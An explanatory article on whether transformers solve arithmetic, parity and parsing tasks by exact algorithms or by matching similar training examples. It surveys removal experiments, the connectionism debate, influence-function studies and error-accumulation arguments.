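# Why transformers often rely on similarity rather than algorithms in arithmetic, logic and parsing

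## What is the difference between following a rule and matching similar examples?

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers also train transformers, often small ones, on tasks with exact rules, such as adding two numbers, evaluating a logical formula or checking whether the brackets in an expression match. A transformer can get a near-perfect test score on such a task by carrying out a procedure that works for every input. But it may also score that well because the test questions closely resemble its training questions, in which case it will be less accurate on questions that are less similar.

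*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical results, states the common view that transformers often rely on similarity-based heuristics where the task calls for an algorithm. How informative this claim is depends on what counts as similar and on how anyone could tell whether a model is using such a heuristic or an algorithm.

### How a transformer produces an answer

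A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols such as digits. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes how much weight to give the other positions it can access, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to that position's vector. In "47+48=", for example, the position after the equals sign can take in information from the 7 and the 8. The second part, the feed-forward layer, transforms each position's vector separately. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, liken attention to a computer's memory addressing, because information at one position can direct the network to another. After the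 last layer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Training slightly adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable.

A forward pass is one run through all of the model's layers, and it produces one output token. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, whether the numbers to be added have two digits or two hundred. A model can perform more steps by writing out intermediate ones before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as working memory. These written steps are called a chain of thought, or a scratchpad when training has fixed their format. Column addition shows why they help. A person adding 47 and 48 starts on the right, adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4+4+1 to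 get 9. A model that writes the answer directly from left to right has to produce the 9 first, so it has to work out the carry within a single pass.

### Algorithms, memory and shortcuts

A discrete task has symbols as its inputs and outputs, and an exact rule determines the answer. A close answer is still wrong, so 94 is as incorrect for 47+48 as 12 is. An algorithm for such a task is a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every valid input, including inputs unlike those in training. Memorisation means storing the answers to the training questions, which doesn't help with new ones. A similarity heuristic falls between the two and bases its answer on how closely the input or its parts resemble training examples. "Shortcut" is a broader term for any solution that fits the training distribution without implementing the rule that generated it.

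In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2003) describes a simple network (not a transformer) that he trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only numbers that end in 0. When he then gave it 1111, it generally answered 1110. That answer is consistent with the training data, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" give the same result for every number that ends in 0. The two rules differ only on numbers that end in 1, which were not in the training data.

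Most tests for rules use out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Systematic generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of known parts. Length generalisation means correctly handling inputs longer than any in training, such as twelve-digit sums when a model was trained only on sums of up to five digits. A procedure can do both easily if it exploits compositionality, the property that a rule builds the answer to a whole from the answers to its parts. For example, the value of "(true and false) or true" depends only on the value of the bracket, the final "true" and what "or" does, so a procedure that works part by part can evaluate the formula without having seen it before.

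When a network is tested can also matter. Some networks fit their training data early, score badly on new inputs for a long time, and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this late jump grokking. A network that seems only to memorise its training data at one point in training may have a general solution later.

### Why arithmetic and parity separate the candidates

On many everyday tasks, similar inputs have similar answers, so a learner that relies on similarity does well. Discrete tasks break that link to different degrees. Take 47+48 again, and suppose a model saw 46+48=94 and 48+48=96 in training. Both answers are close to the correct one, 95, and begin with the same digit. But they end in 4 and 6, as do the other two sums one step away (47+47 and 47+49), so a model that chooses among digit symbols has no 5 to copy. A learner that could treat answers as quantities and take the exact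 midpoint would get 95. Even the first digit is reliable only when the sum is not close to a carry; for example, 47+52 is 99, but 48+52 is 100.

Two bit strings of any length that differ in a single bit always have opposite parity, meaning that one has an odd number of ones and the other an even number. For example, 1011 has three ones, so it is odd, and flipping any one bit gives an even string (0011, 1111, 1001 or 1010). Parity therefore has the highest possible sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output. A learner that predicted a string's parity by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the strings one flip away, would be wrong every time.

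Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, turned this observation into a theorem. They studied learners that compute

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are stored examples, K is a Gaussian measure of similarity that shrinks with distance, b is a constant, and αᵢ sets how strongly each example counts for or against an answer. To get parity right on all strings of d bits, at least 2^(d−1) of the αᵢ must differ from zero. For 20 bits that is 524,288 stored examples, half of all the strings there are. A program for the same job fits on a line or two: keep a single bit and flip it at every 1. The theorem does assume that the xᵢ are themselves bit strings. If they may sit anywhere in space, d+1 of them are enough, though such a learner is no longer comparing its input with examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends the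 difficulty from Gaussian similarity to every measure that rotating the space leaves unchanged, a class that includes the one describing very wide fully connected networks.

A trained transformer may still succeed at parity, because it does not have to use a fixed measure of similarity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), even simpler networks generalised well on the parity of seven-bit strings after training on 100 of the 128 possible strings, where a nearest-neighbour vote would have given wrong answers. They did not generalise well on five-bit strings, where they had fewer examples to learn from.

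### What counts as similar

The claim that a model relies on similarity means different things depending on where similarity is measured. On the surface, 47+48 resembles 46+48 because the numbers are close. If a model relies on that resemblance, removing nearby sums from its training data should lower its accuracy.

Problems can also be similar in their parts. The sums 47+48, 17+28 and 87+38 each add a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8, so all three answers end in 5. A model that combines this pattern with a rough estimate of the total will answer 95 for 47+48, and may not need any training example near that sum. This method is already partway to an algorithm, but it should fail when the parts are new or must be combined in a way that was never needed in training.

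Similarity can also mean closeness between the vectors inside the model. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) calls a rule abstract if it refers to no particular inputs, as in "map any input to itself" rather than "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*". A network can seem to follow the abstract rule because the vector for an unfamiliar token happens to lie close to the vectors of familiar ones. It then succeeds only on tokens whose vectors are close enough. Describing a network as matching similar examples becomes uninformative, however, if its vectors already encode the answer. If a network gave every bit string a vector that depended only on the string's parity, the nearest neighbours would always have the right answer, but the network would already have computed parity to produce the vectors.

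Psychologists have also had trouble separating rules from similarity. Pothos (2005), in *The rules versus similarity distinction*, treats a rule as a similarity judgement based on only one or a few of an object's properties. Rules and overall resemblance then sit at two ends of a single scale. Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, objected that the two do not conflict and that a mind can use either or both in the same domain. The single scale works well for sorting objects by colour or shape, but badly for parity, which is clearly a rule even though it depends on every bit of the input.

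Following a rule also takes memory, so the use of memory doesn't distinguish it from matching examples. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that adding 42 and 57 by columns requires knowing that 2+7 is 9 and 4+5 is 9. They ask whether a finite and easily covered set of such "unit rules" is enough for the task. A table of the hundred one-digit sums, together with a way of carrying, handles numbers of any length. A table of the ten thousand sums of two numbers below 100 handles only those sums, unless the model also treats its entries as columns and carries between them, which is an algorithm in base 100. The difference depends on how small the memorised units are and how freely the model can reuse them.

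### The dispute over connectionism

Arguments about whether neural networks can follow rules are much older than transformers. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind by networks of simple interconnected units. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where one can learn any entry without the rest. A symbolic system is automatically systematic because it builds both sentences from the same parts. A network might have one ability and lack the other, so in their view networks could at best describe how a brain implements a symbolic system. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky granted that systematicity takes work to obtain in a network,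 and proposed doing so by binding a vector for each word to a vector for its role in the sentence. Marcus argued more narrowly that networks can represent rules, but that the standard training method adjusts the connections to each output separately and so does not carry a rule over to outputs it has never exercised, which is how his network arrived at 1110. Griffiths and colleagues argue that the abilities of modern networks undermine the old case for symbols in the mind, while Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reply that the challenge was to explain systematicity, and that a network's systematic behavior alone does not explain it.

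### Three kinds of evidence

Hu and colleagues define case-based reasoning by a test in which they remove the training cases that resemble a problem, train the model again, and see whether accuracy on the problem collapses. A model that has learned the rule of addition should not need nearby sums in its training data to solve 47+48. Because the experimenters control what is missing, a collapse is better evidence that the model depends on similar cases than high accuracy on familiar problems is. The remaining data must still be enough to teach the rule, so Hu and colleagues make sure that every token in the test set also occurs in training. However, retraining produces a new model, and a network that finds no rule without the deleted cases might have found one with them. The method therefore shows what a model learns from a given training set but reveals little about the mechanism inside it.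 Retraining the largest language models is also too expensive for most researchers.

An easier way to tell the two apart is to change the test and leave training alone. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, illustrate such a test with coloured shapes. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both labelled "fep", and must then label a green circle. Colour alone predicts the labels, so a learner that follows a rule answers "dax". A learner that compares overall resemblance has a tie, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, gave a test of this design to small transformers. The transformers followed the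 one predictive feature when they had learned the labels in training, but split evenly between the two answers when the labelled examples appeared only in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the predictive feature in the prompt, and one with a billion hardly did so at all. The same architecture can evidently produce both behaviours, at least on a problem with two features, which is much simpler than multi-digit arithmetic.

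Passing a test like this does not prove that a model has the rule. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue that success at a task described by a rule shows that the model has internalised the rule only if it would have failed otherwise, and experimenters seldom know whether it would have. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the extreme case of a language with exactly four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A model could handle it perfectly with a list of those sentences, without analysing any of them into parts. Larger and more unusual test sets make a list less plausible but do not rule out subtler shortcuts.

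A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a system lacks the rule. English speakers stumble over "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that they know the grammar but have limited resources for applying it. Griffiths and colleagues think a similar explanation may account for some of the failures of networks on long inputs. A failure does show that the model, as run, does not compute the right answer for every valid input.

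The remaining option is to change the model's internal vectors or switch off components while it runs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) applies Smolensky's scheme to several language models. In this scheme, a sentence's vector has the form W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where each fᵢ stands for a word, each rᵢ for its role, ⊗ is the product that binds the two, and W and b stretch and shift the result. Vectors built from this formula could replace the models' own with little change in behaviour. When the researchers moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such an edit is good evidence that the model uses this structure, and tests of inputs and outputs alone cannot provide that evidence. It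 doesn't show whether the model uses the structure in an exact procedure or a rough heuristic, since a neatly organised representation could serve either. Researchers also have to guess what to look for, and a model may contain a solution that nobody has thought to test.

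## What happens when nearby examples are removed from training?

Hu and colleagues ran their removal test on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums, it answered all the others correctly. They then started again from the original GPT-2 and withheld the 441 sums in which both numbers lie between 40 and 60. On a grid with one number along each side, these sums form a square around 50+50. Although the training data now included more than 95% of all sums, accuracy collapsed in the middle of the square. The model still did well near the edges, where the closest training sums were only a few steps away.

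Reducing the square's side from 20 to 10 eliminated the hole, and GPT-2 got every withheld sum right. Increasing the side to 30 or 40 made accuracy worse. When the researchers moved the square, the hole moved with it. They also repeated some training sums so that the numbers from 40 to 60 were as common as the rest, but the hole remained. It was visible from about the fourth pass through the data and was still there after the hundredth.

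The same thing happened on four other tasks. Two were variants of addition, one in base 9 and the other modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The third was computing a+2b+3. The fourth was a word problem in which the model has to work out how many rabbits and chickens are on a farm from the number of heads and legs.

### Larger models and wider ranges

Neither widening the range of numbers to 500, with the square enlarged in proportion, nor training a much larger network eliminated the drop in accuracy inside the withheld square. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2, from scratch on base-9 addition. It scored 92% on a random split but 30.2% inside a withheld square. In a run with larger numbers, it correctly answered 788 for 400+388 but gave 500 for 400+400, even though 400 comes directly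 after 388 in base 9.

The result changed when the researchers started from Llama-2-7B, which was already pretrained on a large amount of text. This model had no clear hole, and its errors lay along lines of equal sums, both inside and outside the square. On numbers longer than those in training, its accuracy was 92% at four digits, 74% at five and 51% at six, so it had not learned a procedure that works at any length. But proximity to training sums does not explain 92% accuracy at a new length. When the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, the hole came back. They conclude that pretraining gives a model biases that suit particular notations, rather than a general ability to learn rules. Alternatively, the model may have learned much of the procedure for digits during pretraining, then had to learn it again for letters from data with a gap.

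Results from GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, are harder to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' view. They fine-tuned it on base-9 sums of numbers below 700, withholding a square of number pairs 300 wide on each side. The model got 97.5% of the withheld sums right, compared with 99.98% under a random split. Hu and colleagues interpret this small gap as a sign of case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. But at the centre of the square, the nearest training sum differs by about 150 in one of its numbers. If a case that far away still counts as similar, it is hard to say what result would have shown that the model was following a rule.

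### Why 47+48 failed and 42+43 did not

Hu and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with a scratchpad, using sums that showed the column steps before the answer. When the removed square had a side of 20 or more, the scratchpad raised accuracy sharply, and accuracy no longer fell much as the square grew. With a side of 20, the errors filled two triangles within the square, where almost every answer was wrong. The long sides of the triangles followed the lines where a column begins to carry. One triangle contained 47+48, which requires adding 4+4+1 in the tens column. The model could answer 42+43, which requires only 4+4 in that column.

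The researchers' explanation is that the model succeeds if every step of the scratchpad occurred in training and fails otherwise. This fits other evidence that transformers reuse familiar fragments of a computation. But whether a step "occurred" depends on whether the model can use in one column what it learned in another. Every sum with a 4 in both tens places lies inside the removed square, so in training the model never saw 4+4 in the tens column, with or without a carry. It must have learned 4+4=8 from the ones column, in sums such as 14+24, or during GPT-2's original training. It could not have learned 4+4+1 from the ones column, because that column never receives a carry.

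The larger triangle covers sums of 100 or more. It contains 57+58, which needs 5+5+1, another step that occurs nowhere in the training data. But judging by its shape, it also contains 52+53, which needs 5+5 in the tens column with no incoming carry. The training data includes this step in the ones column, in sums such as 15+25. The model therefore seems to have shared part of what it learned between columns (4+4 makes 8) but not all of it (5+5 leaves a 0 and a carry). Someone who had learned column addition would use the same rules in every column.

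### Does a hole rule out an algorithm?

Hu and colleagues count column addition as rule-based because it needs only a small set of at most 200 unit rules, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. The square with a side of 20 removes four of these rules from the training data (4+4+1, 4+5+1, 5+4+1 and 5+5+1), although every token still occurs there. A program that filled in a table of column steps from the same data would also fail on 47+48, even though it was doing column addition. The failure does rule out a simpler procedure that adds the two digits and then adds the carry. The model had ample evidence for that procedure, since the carry adds one in all 96 other steps that have a carry. Missing steps explain less of the original hole, where the model wrote no steps and its accuracy depended on the distance to the edge.

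Training on every column step is not enough either. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes small models that were trained on all two-digit sums, which cover all 200 column steps, but still failed on three-digit sums. A model could fail on the same small numbers when they were written in a different layout. Models also used the leading position of the answer as a sign that a carry had happened, rather than as a digit with a place value. After the researchers fixed this second problem, the model often got the upper part of the answer right but attached the wrong lower digits.

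Another complication is that GPT-2 has a single token for each number below 100, so it receives 47 as one symbol rather than a 4 and a 7. It must learn which digits each symbol stands for before it can add by columns. The triangles suggest that GPT-2 did learn this, at least when its training data spelled out the steps. Llama-2 processes numbers digit by digit and still had a hole when trained from scratch, so whole-number tokens are not the only cause.

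Modular addition shows more clearly that it matters which examples are missing, as well as how many. Earlier studies had found that small transformers can learn a general method for it after long training on randomly chosen sums. Hu and colleagues copied one such set-up, with the numbers 0 to 58 and remainders after division by 59, and trained five networks for 20,000 passes. A random 80% of the sums had been enough for perfect accuracy. When a square was withheld, the networks trained on 92% of the sums but still failed on part of the square. *Assign and Add* (2026), which also used a small transformer and 59 numbers, found that about a quarter of all pairs was enough for the network to generalise to the rest if they were chosen at random.

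These networks failed because one group of 17 symbols never appears together with another in training, and they had to infer all of those combinations at once. A lack of numerically close sums to copy cannot explain the failure, because a network trained from scratch on whole-number tokens begins with no information that 30 is close to 31. Suppose every number n is renamed 2n, again taking the remainder after division by 59. The withheld numbers, 21 to 37, become 42, 44, 46 and so on, and nearly every withheld sum now has training sums one step away. The network would still do just as badly, because all the sums stay true and its task is the same.

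Other ways of thinning the data do less harm. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) reports that small networks still generalised on modular addition after four diagonals of the table were removed, such as all pairs in which the first number is exactly 1 more than the second. When one of the two orders of every sum was also removed, the networks failed to generalise if trained on 50% of the remaining sums but succeeded with 80%. Making examples rare also does less harm than removing them. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models trained on random sums of numbers up to 999 stayed mostly accurate on sums that random sampling seldom produces, such as 999+999, which carries in every column. They did worse when adding three or four numbers.

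Transformers can sometimes recover a missing case that similarity would get wrong. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict a row of bits that updates in steps. Each bit's next value is the parity of that bit and its two neighbours. There are eight possible three-bit patterns, and Gray never scored the model's prediction for one of them during training. As with any parity task, a vote among the patterns most similar to the hidden one must get it wrong. After short training, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing answer. With longer training, 47 of 60 runs recovered it for the patterns that had failed at first.

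Gray's data still contained indirect evidence of the missing answer. The model predicted four steps in a row, so a mistake on the hidden pattern spoiled later predictions that did count towards its score. On a related rule, none of ten runs succeeded when the model predicted only one step ahead. GPT-2 had no such evidence for the withheld sums, because nothing else in its training depended on getting 47+48 right. Failure on withheld examples therefore does not show that a transformer cannot find the rule.

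### Wrong answers and altered rules

Researchers can also keep every training example but mislabel some. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, about one in 400 of those possible, and gave 5% of the sums random wrong answers. For example, 3012+2473 was labelled 7143 instead of 5485. The model first learned to give the correct leading digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, and only later memorised their wrong answers. A learner that stored each case separately should have picked up the wrong answers as quickly as the right ones.

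Du and colleagues decoded the vectors of a model that had memorised wrong answers to mislabelled sums. One layer before the end, about half of these sums still yielded the correct leading digit and about a tenth yielded the memorised one. The last layer then switched to the memorised digit. This is good evidence that the model did not simply store cases. It is weaker evidence that the model used an exact algorithm, because the analysis covers only the first digit, which a rough estimate of the total usually gets right. Some of the units involved look like parts of such an estimate. One was active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and the model memorised one wrong answer partly by suppressing this unit for that sum alone.

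With large language models, researchers can change the rules of arithmetic instead of removing examples from training. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) took ordinary calculations from a popular set of school problems and applied one of nine changes, such as swapping two digits, negating the result or making the plus sign mean multiplication. The models saw examples of the new rule in the prompt, sometimes with a description. Without either, most scored just under 20%, the share of questions where the ordinary answer is still correct under the new rule.

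GPT-5, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 73.3% after eight examples and 87.2% after 512. When the rule was stated as well, it scored 96.4%. The best other model given 512 examples without the rule scored 65.2%. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, often went back to ordinary arithmetic on the digit-swapping and digit-reversing tasks even after 512 examples. This shows a strong tendency toward ordinary arithmetic but not what produces it, since a model with an exact algorithm for ordinary addition could make the same mistake. Some answers counted as errors may also follow a different rule that fits the examples.

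Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence of narrow learning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on all nine changes and tested it on new problems with the same changes. Accuracy rose by 55 points on negation, which only requires adding a minus sign, and fell by 21 points on digit swapping. When they left one change out of training and tested on it, negation was again the only one with a large gain. In most cases, the model had learned to solve the training problems without learning the changes themselves.

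### Tracing answers back to the training text

Before these experiments, researchers had noticed that language models calculate better with common numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. They then showed GPT-J a few examples and gave it multiplication problems. Its accuracy was more than 70 points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. It was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. On addition problems, which the model got right about 90% of the time, the gap between the most and least frequent tenths was 15 to 17 points.

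An exact procedure should work as well for 23 as for 24, so GPT-J clearly did not have one for multiplication. The comparison is weaker evidence about what it had instead. Razeghi and colleagues did not change how often numbers appeared in training, and common numbers tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply. A model with a partly correct method and poor vectors for rare numbers would produce a similar gap. GPT-J is also very weak by current standards, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

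Influence functions estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied them to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations. The models wrote out their steps.

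For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. The answer to a mathematical question appeared there 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers found answers to intermediate steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. The influential documents often contained similar calculations with other numbers. For slopes, they often gave the formula or code that applied it. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whatever numbers they contained.

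Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents and do not retrieve answers. This counts against the view that models look up nearby sums. It counts less against similarity in a broader sense, because a worked calculation with other numbers is itself a similar example, and a model could imitate its form without having an exact procedure. The researchers also note that they sampled only a small part of the pretraining data and may have missed rare documents that matter most, which would weaken their conclusion. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

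Ruis and colleagues checked their ranking method on fine-tuning data, where deleting the highest-ranked documents lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones did. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on small models. They trained each model with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. None of their tests involved arithmetic.

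In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic with a related method, using models small enough to retrain. The training data included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The larger model solved all 200 test problems in the new order, as long as the numbers stayed within the trained range. Scores for the effect of each piece of training text over a whole run predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. Scores over short stretches of training were accurate, but only the ranking of broad types of text carried over to a second run, not the ranking of individual pieces. This supports the general finding by Ruis and colleagues that procedural text matters more than it supports any claim about a particular document.

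Lee and colleagues then removed whole types of training text when the skill was starting to appear. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems. When they instead removed the same amount of text at random, it solved 148. Without isolated facts such as 88×2=176, it solved 126. None of the deleted worked examples had the operations in the same order as the test problems, so the model cannot have needed them as near copies. But it may have needed them partly for their layout, because no other type of text had the same format as the test.

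## How far can a model get by recombining pieces it has seen?

A model that has never seen 47×48 has probably seen 7×8, 4×8 and many other parts of the calculation. If it can reuse them, it doesn't need to have seen a similar problem as a whole. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers reuse such parts by matching fragments of familiar calculations rather than by following a procedure. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but their way of dividing a problem into parts is still useful.

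### A calculation as a graph

A computation graph is a diagram of the steps an algorithm takes on one input. Each node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values that produced it. For 7×49, the graph starts from 7, 4 and 9. Long multiplication first computes 7×9=63, which splits into a digit to write down, 3, and a carry, 6. Then 7×4 gives 28, and adding the carry makes 34. This splits into 3 and 4, and joining all the digits gives 343. The longest chain of arrows runs from 7 through 63, 6, 34 and 4 to 343, so the graph is five steps deep.

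A subgraph is a part of this graph, such as the 34 and everything used to compute it. A scratchpad lists the graph's nodes in order, each one after the values it depends on.

### Which digits can a model guess?

A model can get some digits of a product right without most of the graph. To predict which ones, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the input digits X. The result is 0 if X is no help and 1 if X settles the matter.

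The last digits of the two factors together score 1 for the last digit of the product. For example, 47×48 ends in 6 because 7×8 is 56, whatever the other digits are. The first digits of the factors together score 0.79 for the first digit of the product. Both factors here begin with 4, so the product lies between 40×40=1,600 and 49×49=2,401 and must begin with 1 or 2. The first digits of the factors score only about 0.1 for the second digit of the product. The middle digits are the hardest to guess because they depend on many parts of the calculation at once.

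GPT-4 and the other models the researchers tested fitted this pattern. Even when their answers were wrong overall, they often got the first digit, the last digit and the number of trailing zeros right. A correct last digit is weak evidence about the method, because long multiplication also computes it from just the last digits of the two numbers. A correct first digit in a wrong answer is stronger evidence, because long multiplication produces that digit at the end, after all the carries. A model that gets it right while getting the middle wrong has probably estimated it separately.

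### Training on every small problem

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on three tasks. The first was multiplication, with about 1.8 million problems of up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two. The second used about 41,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and what each person owns. The third was to choose numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two neighbours. The best choice from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to shorter lists, solves this quickly. GPT-3 trained on about 142,000 lists of up to five numbers.

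GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it on scratchpads did not change this. The researchers kept training it on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, in case a general solution appeared late, as happens in grokking. This cost about $90,000 and did not improve accuracy on larger problems.

GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens that don't match their digits, but this doesn't fully explain its errors, and neither does the difficulty of multiplying larger numbers than those seen in training. The researchers trained GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, from scratch on 90 million multiplications of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems, which were well within its training range.

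### Familiar subgraphs and faulty steps

If GPT-3 was matching fragments, it should have done better on problems with familiar fragments. For each value in a model's written calculation, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the subgraph that produced it occurred in the training data. In both multiplication and the list task, the subgraphs behind correct answers had occurred considerably more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that the models were doing "linearized subgraph matching", finding similar stretches of written-out calculation in the training data and joining them.

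This evidence is correlational. The researchers did not vary how often a subgraph occurred in training, and the common subgraphs may simply have been easier. The measure is also biased towards their conclusion. They define it using the steps the model wrote, and a mistaken step such as 7×9=53 never occurs in correct training data. Wrong answers would therefore seem to use rarer subgraphs even if the model had learned the algorithm and made random errors.

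The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes into types. If a model writes 7×9=53 while working out 7×49, it has made a local error, a wrong step from correct inputs. If it then carries the 5, adds 28+5=33 and answers 333, the later values are propagation errors, which come from correct steps on wrong inputs. If it instead writes 28+5=34, it has made a restoration error, a wrong step that gives the correct value.

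GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt and GPT-3 after scratchpad training both got almost all values near the start of the graph fully correct, but almost none near the end. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that models can perform single steps but not combine them. However, an early mistake carries through to every value that depends on it, so a person who knows long multiplication but is occasionally careless would also make more propagation errors than local ones.

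Restoration errors are harder to explain as carelessness, and they were common in the puzzles and the list task. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size left out of the scratchpad training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. Most of the correct answers therefore cannot have come from the written steps alone. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised many products during pretraining. It may also have estimated the answer in parallel with the steps, or the few problems it got right may have been unusual ones, such as products of round numbers.

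### Do small errors add up?

A model could also fail on large problems because it makes occasional mistakes, whatever method it uses. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. Then a calculation of n steps succeeds with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per step, a calculation of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 500 steps succeeds less than 1% of the time.

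Dziri and colleagues proved versions of this result for operations done side by side and for operations done in a chain. The version for chains allows for recovery. Let sₙ be the probability that the value after n steps is correct, and let c be the probability that a wrong value becomes correct again at the next step. In the simplest case,

sₙ = (1−ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1−sₙ₋₁),

which settles at c/(c+ε) as the chain gets longer. The researchers assume that recovery happens only by luck, so that c is far smaller than ε and the model almost always fails in the end. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. With an error rate of 1% and a 9% chance of repairing a wrong value at each step, accuracy levels off at 90% however long the chain is.

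The argument applies to anyone who makes mistakes, including a person multiplying on paper, so it can't show that a model lacks the algorithm. It also doesn't explain GPT-3's results well. With scratchpads, GPT-3 scored at least 92% on every problem size in its training data. A three-digit by three-digit problem has one and a half times as many digit products as a three-digit by two-digit one, so a constant error rate per step would reduce a score of 92% to about 88%. GPT-3's accuracy collapsed instead, so its individual steps must have become much less reliable on larger problems, which fits reliance on familiar fragments better than an accumulation of random slips.

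Later studies have challenged the assumption that errors are constant and independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text depend on distant context, and that the reliability of a long output depends on getting those tokens right. The paper draws on other people's findings and does not measure the error rates itself. Its argument is also less convincing for arithmetic, where nearly every digit matters.

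Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's errors are independent of each other. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then had them keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but when they answered without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The models also made more new mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the conversation history, so errors were not independent and accuracy fell faster than the simple formula predicts. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering did not make more mistakes after seeing wrong totals. GPT-5, which also reasons first, added up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. If it never corrected itself, it made at most about one error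 per 10,000 steps.

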